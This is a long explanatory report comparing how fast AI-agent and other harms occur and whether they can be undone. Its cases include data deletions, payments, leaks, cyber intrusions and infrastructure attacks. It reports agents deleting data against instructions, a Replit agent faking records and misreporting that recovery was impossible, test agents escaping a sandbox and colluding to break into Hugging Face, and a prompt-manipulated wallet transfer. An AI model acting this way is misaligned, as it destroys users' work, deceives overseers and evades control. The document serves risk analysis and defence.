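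Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked for a script that would safely clean up temporary files. A test correctly identified his home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted that directory. Guillemot was watching and stopped the process, but too late to save 700 GB of data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but rebuilt most of the data from code repositories, session logs and other traces.

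An agent can also be wrong when it says that deleted data cannot be recovered. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform, when the agent deleted his live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), which evidently describes the same incident without naming Replit, adds that the agent then tried to generate fake records to hide the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

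The most expensive case may not have involved an AI agent. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared from the server of its production company, Mastiff. Anonymous sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's explanation changed during the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. The second statement leaves open the possibility that a person deleted the season using an AI tool, but the third does not. TV4 has not published the investigation,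 so the cause remains disputed.

Everyone agrees that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. According to Digital Trends, the new edit will involve hundreds of people and has delayed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The loss is hard to classify. The new edit may adequately replace the old one, which would make the deletion reversible with a great deal of extra work. Even then, the hundreds of days of work and the autumn broadcast can't be recovered.

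| Case | Time taken to delete | What survived elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Railway's off-site backups | Data recovered after about three days |
| Claude Code and the junctions | 103 seconds | No remote copy | No reported recovery |
| Baude's notes | Under a lunch break | Copies in Dropbox | Files recovered |
| Guillemot's home directory | Not reported | Scattered copies and logs | Most data rebuilt |
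| Replit | Not reported | An earlier version of the database | Database restored |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Not reported, and the cause is disputed | Raw footage only | New edit, premiere in 2027 |

The fastest deletion in the table was reversible, and the time taken to delete data does not predict whether it can be recovered. Recovery depended on which copies survived and whether anyone found them in time. A similar case from March 2026 shows that even a surviving copy may take effort to reach. Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course site, and Chandler reports that Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours, after the founder upgraded to a plan with faster support.

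Organisations usually need hours to notice and respond. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey in which 600 heads of information security estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours on average and responding takes another eight. That total of 15 hours is 6,000 times as long as the PocketOS deletion but less than a third of Railway's new 48-hour window. The estimate comes from a security vendor, Trellix, and covers hard-to-spot abuses as well as sudden losses. People tend to notice a deleted database quickly, as Crane did within minutes.

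### How often agents cause this kind of damage

The largest public count comes from Cyera, a security company that sells a product for controlling agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public reports and identified 344 verified cases relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

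Cyera classed 137 cases as real-world damage, a category that includes financial harm and deleted data and code, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance*. Another 59 cases involved poor access control, bypassed safeguards or agents gaining extra privileges. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that 65 of the 137 damage cases involved deletion. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running a dangerous command.

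These figures show that such incidents recur but not how likely they are. Nobody knows how many agent runs took place over the same period, and a deleted database is more likely to be reported in the news than a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Companies also have reasons to keep their failures private.

Cyera, which has a commercial interest in the answer, estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Confirmation helps only if the person approving knows something the agent does not. The estimate is plausible for PocketOS, where a person asked to approve deleting a live volume would probably have refused. It is less convincing for the junctions, where the developer might have approved a clean-up of what looked like a test folder.

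### When a payment becomes final

A sender may lose the ability to cancel a payment long before losing the last chance to get the money back. Banking rules mostly define when a payment can no longer be cancelled. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012), the international standard for payment and settlement systems, defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer". A transfer through Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, becomes final when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or notifies it of the credit, whichever comes first. European rules for instant payments in euros require the money to reach the recipient within ten seconds.

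Finality lets the recipient's bank pass the money on without fear of a reversal, but it does not always entitle the recipient to keep the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 a federal court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, so Citibank could still seek the rest of the money more than two years after the transfer became final.

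| Type of payment | When the sender loses control | What may still get the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Large US bank transfer (Fedwire) | On credit or notice to the receiving bank, usually at once | Return by the recipient, or a court |
| Euro instant payment | Within about 10 seconds | A recall request, which can fail, or a court |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | When the bank sends the batch | A reversal within five banking days for specified errors, if the money is still there |
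| Card payment | On authorisation | A refund or a dispute, often for up to about 120 days |
| Bitcoin | When a block includes it, on average after about 10 minutes | Voluntary return, or a court if anyone can identify the recipient |

Bitcoin has no central operator that can declare a payment final. Instead, computers on the network add blocks of transactions to a shared chain, and each new block makes the earlier ones harder to replace. Satoshi Nakamoto's original *Bitcoin* paper (2008) calculates the chance that an attacker could ever overtake the honest chain from $z$ blocks behind. If the attacker controls a share $q$ of the computing power, with $q$ below one half, the chance is

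$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{z}$$

An attacker with a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power who is six blocks behind has a $(1/9)^6$ chance of catching up, or about one in 530,000. Nakamoto's fuller calculation also allows for blocks the attacker prepares secretly while the recipient waits, and gives a chance of about one in 4,000. Six blocks take about an hour, a common waiting time for large payments.

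This calculation concerns fraud and doesn't help someone who has paid the wrong person by mistake. They can sometimes replace a Bitcoin payment while it waits to be included in a block, but after that they can't cancel it or ask a bank to reverse it. Elsewhere, the companies that issue some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. In 2016, most of the Ethereum network adopted a software change that returned funds taken in a large theft, but few mistaken payments will lead a network to do that.

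An agent can send money in one action with either a company's bank login or a wallet key. The bank customer may still be able to recover the money through an outside process, which places the transfer in class R3, while the wallet's owner usually has to rely on a stranger's goodwill. A spending limit or a delay on payments to new recipients matters more for the wallet because so little can be done afterwards.

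### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, more than $460 million. This is the best-documented example of software losing a fortune within an hour, though it did not involve AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in an October 2013 order against the company.

Knight's system for sending orders to the stock exchanges ran on eight servers. Before a new trading programme began, a technician copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived, the old function kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when an order had been filled.

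Knight's system was handling 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Averaged over that period, Knight made roughly 1,500 trades and lost about $170,000 each second. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell, and it lost money closing these positions.

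Knight took longer to detect and respond to the error than the error took to do its harm. It had a chance to stop the trading before it started. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

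The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, and trades in the others stood. Knight's case is a realistic example of how much an automated system can lose in under an hour. The loss was possible because the software had direct access to the market and, the regulator found, Knight lacked controls that would have blocked orders once they exceeded its capital limits.

### Transfers by AI agents

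There is much less public evidence of AI agents sending money by mistake than of agents deleting data. Cyera lists unauthorised financial operations and runaway spending on paid software services among the outcomes it found. These differ because a company can negotiate a large bill with its supplier, whereas a transfer puts the money in somebody else's hands.

The clearest example of an agent making a transfer against its instructions comes from a game. In November 2024 the developers of Freysa, an AI agent, gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to get the money. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming payments. The agent called the function, which sent the player about $47,000.

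Nobody was wronged, since the players had paid for this chance, but the transfer shows how little the final act requires. The agent had standing access to the money, one message triggered the call, and the blockchain had no way to reverse the payment. The only protection was the wording of an instruction, as it was at PocketOS. A limit on the wallet itself would have worked regardless of what the agent believed about the function.

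### Messages that cannot be recalled

Sending a message also takes one action. A correction can partly repair the damage from a false statement, but a secret cannot be recovered once an outsider has read or copied it. If the secret is a password, its owner can still limit the damage by changing it.

Some email services let a sender cancel a message for a few seconds by holding it back before delivery. As with Railway's 48 hours, the delay has to come before the irreversible step. A few seconds gives a user very little time to cancel a message that an agent sends while they are at lunch.

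A leak is harder to repair when the people affected can't be identified. In a case disclosed in 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had posted 53 images uploaded by users to public hosting sites without the company's knowledge. According to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, OpenAI can't identify the people affected because its systems can no longer connect the images to the accounts that uploaded them. It therefore can't warn them individually, and they can't take steps of their own. Removing the images would not retrieve copies that visitors had already saved.

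The most instructive case of a false message again involves a person, not an AI. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill and that the employee said he had taken it for a real attack. The software's confirmation prompt did not stop him because he believed the alert was true.

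Staff discovered the mistake almost at once, when their own phones received the alert, and by 8:09 the agency had told the governor. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not notify the people who had already received it that it was false. The agency posted corrections on social media at about 8:20. A correction reached phones through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the original. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, and staff spent part of that time working out which type of alert they could use.

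Almost all the delay therefore came after the error was detected. People spent up to 38 minutes expecting a missile. The correction ended that false belief but could not undo whatever they had done in the meantime.

AI agents have also sent false statements to public authorities. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted fabricated information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while carrying out test tasks, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which cites Anthropic's disclosure. The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete and false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Most of this damage is probably reversible, because officials can discard a submission once they know it is false. But they may act on it before then, for example by questioning a suspect because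 of an invented tip, and withdrawing the tip would not undo the interview.

### How much one action can destroy depends on what is within reach

The agents, employees and trading software in these cases already had the access they needed or found it easily, so none had to break in first. The same actions would have done far less damage under narrower permissions. Railway would have refused the deletion request if the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains. With a $100 daily limit on Freysa's wallet, the winning message would have earned only $100.

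An account often gives access to more than its owner thinks. Crane did not know that the token could delete storage, and the developer's test folder contained 614 links into his live files. A list of the agent's official permissions would have included neither. It is safer to ask which copies of the data would survive if the agent used every credential and followed every link available to it.

Keeping copies in several places does not help if one account controls them all. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud, again with no AI agent involved, led to the deletion of the private cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. UniSuper kept duplicates in two regions, but the deletion affected both. Backups with another provider helped it restore its services over the following days.

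An agent with administrative rights at a cloud provider or payment network could harm many organisations in seconds, because one command would reach all of them. Few agents should ever start a run with such rights. An agent that starts with narrower access would first have to obtain more, which takes time.

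## Harms that take hours or days: breaking into and sabotaging computer networks

Organisations divide their networks so that no ordinary account or machine can reach everything. An intruder who gets into one machine usually has only that machine's permissions, and has to gain much wider control to sabotage the whole organisation.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, splits an attack into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, secures lasting access, obtains credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network. Later stages tend to depend on what earlier ones produced. For example, an intruder can't use an administrator's password before finding it, or log in to a server before learning that it exists.

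Intruders spend most of their time finding out which next step will work. Logging in with a stolen password takes seconds, but finding a password that works may take hundreds of failed attempts. Many agents can share this search by trying different machines at once, but none can use a route until one has found it. Sabotage also requires finding the backups and gaining permission to delete them, because otherwise the victim can restore everything.

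### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, could attack software. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

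The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around this restriction, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and went looking for them.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, just under four and a half days later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts.

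| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access and cleaning up |

That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute, rising to 5.3 a minute on 11 July. Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026). The failures did not matter much, because an agent could try something else, and the few successes together were enough to break in.

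METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the incident together. In August METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because so many agents were working at once, the elapsed time of four and a half days understates the work involved.

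The intrusion also spanned many separate test runs, and the agents used the message board to carry progress from one run to the next. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later runs could pick them up.

Some of the preparation happened before 9 July. OpenAI traced the first note from one agent to others back to 12 May. Part of the prototype's training took place while agents had both an unintended message board and unintended internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the internal service that hosted the board. Counted from May, the whole operation lasted about two months, though agents spent most of that time on other tasks rather than attacking Hugging Face.

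### Getting in took longer than spreading

On 11 July an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's data-processing system reveal confidential information, including credentials. Later that day an agent ran its own command on one of the company's machines for the first time. Around midnight the agents gained administrator-level rights to view a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Early on 12 July they showed that they could also create new programs with deep access to the machines in other clusters. OpenAI says the agents went from the first machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

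The agents had already spent more than two days escaping the test environment, gathering information and finding a way in. An outside attacker would not have needed to escape from OpenAI first, and one with a valid employee login could have skipped more of the work. The incident shows that a group of agents can gain this level of access in days, and possibly in less time.

### What the agents took and what they left intact

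The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to production credentials, some internal data and rows from private datasets. They also copied private test files, which fits the view that they were trying to cheat.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), issued only three days after the last recovered action, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. OpenAI's later report adds that an agent modified a private code repository on 13 July and submitted a proposed change, which never reached the live service.

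Hugging Face could repair much of the rest by replacing credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. But it cannot undo the disclosure, because the agents moved some of the private data through public pages, partly in encrypted form.

The agents also sent commands that would have destroyed cloud resources, but as dry runs, which the cloud provider simulates without carrying out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that every destructive cloud command was a dry run. He took this as a sign that the agent was mapping what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". A dry run differs from the real command by a single setting, so the agents held back by choice, and not necessarily because anything in the network would have stopped them.

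### How long destruction would have taken

The agents destroyed nothing, so we can only infer how long destruction would have taken. The PocketOS deletion erased one volume in nine seconds, and the deletion in the junction case removed about 540 files a second. If agents with administrative access had needed ten minutes to send deletion commands to everything within reach, the roughly three days they spent gaining access would have been about 400 times as long as the destruction. If the access time is counted only from the first command on a Hugging Face machine, the ratio is still close to 80.

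The ten-minute figure is a guess, but deletion would have been a small part of the operation even if it had taken two hours.

The extent of the damage is much less certain. The rights the agents gained around midnight let them view one cluster but not change it, and a dry run may end with the provider refusing permission. The agents would also have needed access to the backups to make the loss permanent. Popular public models would probably have survived on the computers of people who had downloaded them, but a customer's private dataset might have had no other copy.

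### Both companies detected the attack late

The main intrusion ran from Saturday to Monday, and the agents had gained administrative access by early Sunday. Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection almost certainly came after the agents had that access. The company's list of improvements includes alerts that reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

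OpenAI had much longer to act. On 27 June, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were passing messages, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

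OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found, Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Hugging Face had under 13 hours to respond between the first command on its machines and widespread administrative access, so it needed faster detection. OpenAI had two weeks, which was ample time, but its staff did not recognise what the early signs meant.

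### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The Hugging Face case is a single incident with unusual conditions, but controlled tests show how reliably agents can complete a whole chain of attack steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over.

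AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarises research on automated hacking, gives 14 hours from AISI's earlier paper on the range, so the estimate is rough. According to the same summary, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

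Models got further through the attacks when they had larger token budgets. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks, in three of ten attempts. The table gives results for budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
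| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The May results come from AISI. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model in June, reached only step 11 on average.

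Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so ten attempts are too few to distinguish models that differ by a few completions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had completed only two of ten in an earlier round. The rise from no complete attacks to six or seven in ten is much harder to attribute to chance. Small gains in reliability at each step can produce such a rise. Under the independence formula, 96% reliability per step gives about three completions in ten, and 98% gives more than five.

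The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, agents are not penalized for setting off alerts, and its designers deliberately included a route to the end. A failed attempt therefore uses up only tokens. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI has another range that simulates an industrial control system, a technology that power grids also use. The newer Mythos Preview completed this range in three of ten attempts.

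### Harder targets and shorter times

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company that does sensitive research and divides its network into three separately managed parts. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software and a dedicated computer for administrators. The designers did not deliberately build an attack route into the network. An agent succeeds by recovering a secret that gives administrative control of the research part.

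AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it in every run they completed. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

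| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which is a better guide than the median to the minimum time needed.

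The newer model was nearly three times as fast on the same network, which suggests that most of the 42.6 hours was work that a better model could shorten or skip, rather than waiting on the network. Computers usually reply in a fraction of a second, unlike cells in a laboratory, so few steps in such an attack have a fixed duration. The exceptions involve people, such as when an intruder must wait for an administrator to log in.

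Each run was also one episode, so a single episode was long enough to take control of a small but well-protected network. Zero Energy is clearer evidence of this than the Hugging Face intrusion, which relied on many runs and a shared message board.

AISI's conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against cyberattacks, and an error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network had no real users. Above all, nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. The chief information security officers in Trellix's survey estimated that detecting and responding to an insider incident takes 15 hours, which is about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and almost three times its fastest.

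In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. Both statements fit the evidence, since many organisations have no staff watching their networks at night or at weekends.

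### How fast human attackers move

Attacks by people provide a check on these times. The security software vendor CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to a second one. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

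These times are not comparable with the 13 hours at Hugging Face, because reaching a second machine is a much smaller step than gaining administrative control of several clusters. They also exclude the time spent breaking in, and they come from a company that benefits when attacks look fast. Even so, they show that a well-prepared intruder can cause an irreversible disclosure within minutes of entering.

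The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, took much longer to prepare. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. On 4 February 2025 the attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to approve large transfers. On 19 February they planted code in that software. Two days later, Bybit staff approved what looked like a routine transfer but gave the attackers control of a wallet holding about $1.5 billion. The attackers emptied it within minutes. Bybit covered its customers' losses with loans and purchases, but it could not cancel the transfers.

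The theft came 17 days after the first compromise. It would have come sooner if the attackers had planted their code earlier, or if Bybit had made a transfer from the right wallet earlier. Once the code was in place, even a faster intruder would have had to wait for that transfer.

NotPetya, a destructive program released on 27 June 2017, shows how much damage one final act can cause. The US and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and delivered NotPetya through its updates. The security company ESET found a hidden entry point in an M.E.Doc update from 14 April, so the attackers had access for more than ten weeks before they released NotPetya.

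Once released, the NotPetya malware spread from machine to machine without further instructions. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The malware looked like ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

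After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers over ten days. It had backups of many individual servers but not of its domain controllers, the machines that control who may use the network. About 150 domain controllers held copies of the same data and updated one another, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. Maersk rebuilt them from a single surviving copy in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

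## Harms with long preparation and a short final act: infrastructure and weapons

NotPetya wiped software, which Maersk could reinstall. To cause large-scale physical harm, an attacker usually needs more than a stolen password, such as detailed knowledge of a power grid, a stock of missiles or a working laboratory. Acquiring these takes at least months, and acquiring the missiles took decades. The final act may take only minutes, so an attack can feel sudden to its victims even when people who later reconstruct it find a long period of preparation.

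| Case | Preparation | Final act | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | About nine months | Three companies hit within 30 minutes of one another | Some ruined devices; power returned within hours |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | About nine months at one plant | Parts of one day | Some damaged control devices; no loss of power or heat |
| Nuclear missile strike (hypothetical) | Decades of work by states | About 10 to 30 minutes of flight | Mass deaths |
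| Tokyo subway, 1995 | About two years of work on nerve agents | Minutes | 13 deaths and thousands of injuries |

### The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls the incidents the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. SANS trains security staff, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies.

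SANS and E-ISAC begin their timeline in March 2015 and estimate that the intruders had access to the companies' networks for more than six months before the blackout. During that time the intruders collected passwords, found a way from the office computers into the control network, and learned to operate three different control systems. They also wrote software to disable the devices that carry commands to substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the intruders tested their tools before using them.

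The blackout itself required little more than ordinary commands. The intruders locked the operators out of their workstations and used the normal control screens to open circuit breakers at one substation after another. SANS and E-ISAC found that malware, which early reports had blamed for the outage, had only helped the intruders get in and delayed the repairs.

Power returned within several hours, after staff switched to manual operation. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 affected substations and suspect that the true figure is higher. The *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, puts it at more than 50.

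Very little of the damage was permanent. The intruders ruined some communication devices beyond repair, so the companies could not remotely control the substations that relied on them and were still working under constraints two months later. But engineers can replace such devices. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though the companies probably considered it severe.

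Six months is more than 8,000 times as long as the 30 minutes within which all three attacks began. The companies had plenty of time to find the intruders, but they do not appear to have been monitoring their control networks for unusual activity. Once the breakers began to open, the operators had only minutes to respond and had lost control of their own screens.

### The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025

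On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attackers did not interrupt energy generation or distribution. They damaged control devices at the farms, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, the intruders had been stealing data since March 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). When they finally tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software blocked the attempt.

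Preparation at that plant lasted about as long as it had in Ukraine, but nobody lost heat or power. The failed wipe shows that defenders can sometimes stop a very short final act, provided the defence is automatic and already in place.

In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant the previous December. The investigation took more than three months and uncovered a previously unobserved attack route involving a private mobile data network. CERT Polska attributes the attack to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it, with moderate confidence, to a different Russian group.

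### When damage to a grid lasts for years

Opening a circuit breaker is reversible because someone can close it again, but an attacker can also destroy heavy equipment. In a 2007 US government test, engineers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator in about three minutes using only commands sent to its control equipment. Recovering from such damage is slow because the equipment must be replaced. In 2024 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks. If an attacker destroyed many transformers at once, the damage would meet the European Commission's draft test for irreversible disruption, which counts repairs that take years.

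Neither the Ukrainian nor the Polish attackers caused damage on this scale. Such attacks are rare partly because few people can plan them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert staff has limited the strategic effect of cyber operations more than anything else, and that AI will ease this shortage.

His argument fits the Ukrainian case. Much of the preparation there was skilled work, such as learning three control systems, and many agents could share it. An AI model has already completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Some delays would remain, because the intruders needed employees to open infected email attachments and needed equipment to test their tools on. A real attack on a grid could therefore take less than nine months, but no public evidence shows how much less.

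### Nuclear weapons: minutes of flight, decades of construction

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but officers must confirm the warning and brief the president. The president might then have 10 minutes or less to decide whether to fire back before the missiles land. US land-based missiles can leave their silos within a few minutes of an order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

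These times leave little room to correct a mistake. On 9 November 1979, a training program made US warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers took about six minutes to establish that the warning was false. That was fast enough that day, but it would have taken more than half the time available for a ten-minute decision.

The speed of a nuclear launch depends on what states have already built. The first atomic bombs took the United States about three years and well over 100,000 workers, and the first intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959. Today's forces also need warning satellites, submarines, secure communications and trained crews. A president inherits standing access to all of this, so the preparation term in the minimum-time formula is close to zero.

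An outsider, whether an AI agent or a terrorist group, has no such access. It would have to take control of launch systems that require several people to act together, or deceive the people who already control them. Deception may be faster because someone who already has launch authority would perform the final act. There is no reliable estimate of how long either would take. If a government gave an AI system authority to launch, however, the system would need only the few minutes that the final act takes.

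### Aum Shinrikyo's five years

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, began trying to develop biological weapons in 1990. It had trained scientists, its own buildings and a lot of money. Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) and concluded that the biological programme failed. The cult carried out several releases, but none is known to have killed anyone.

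Its chemical programme was more successful. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people within days, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. The time this second attack took depends on where the count begins:

- minutes, from the release on the trains
- about two days, from the decision to attack the subway
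- about two years, from the start of the cult's work on nerve agents
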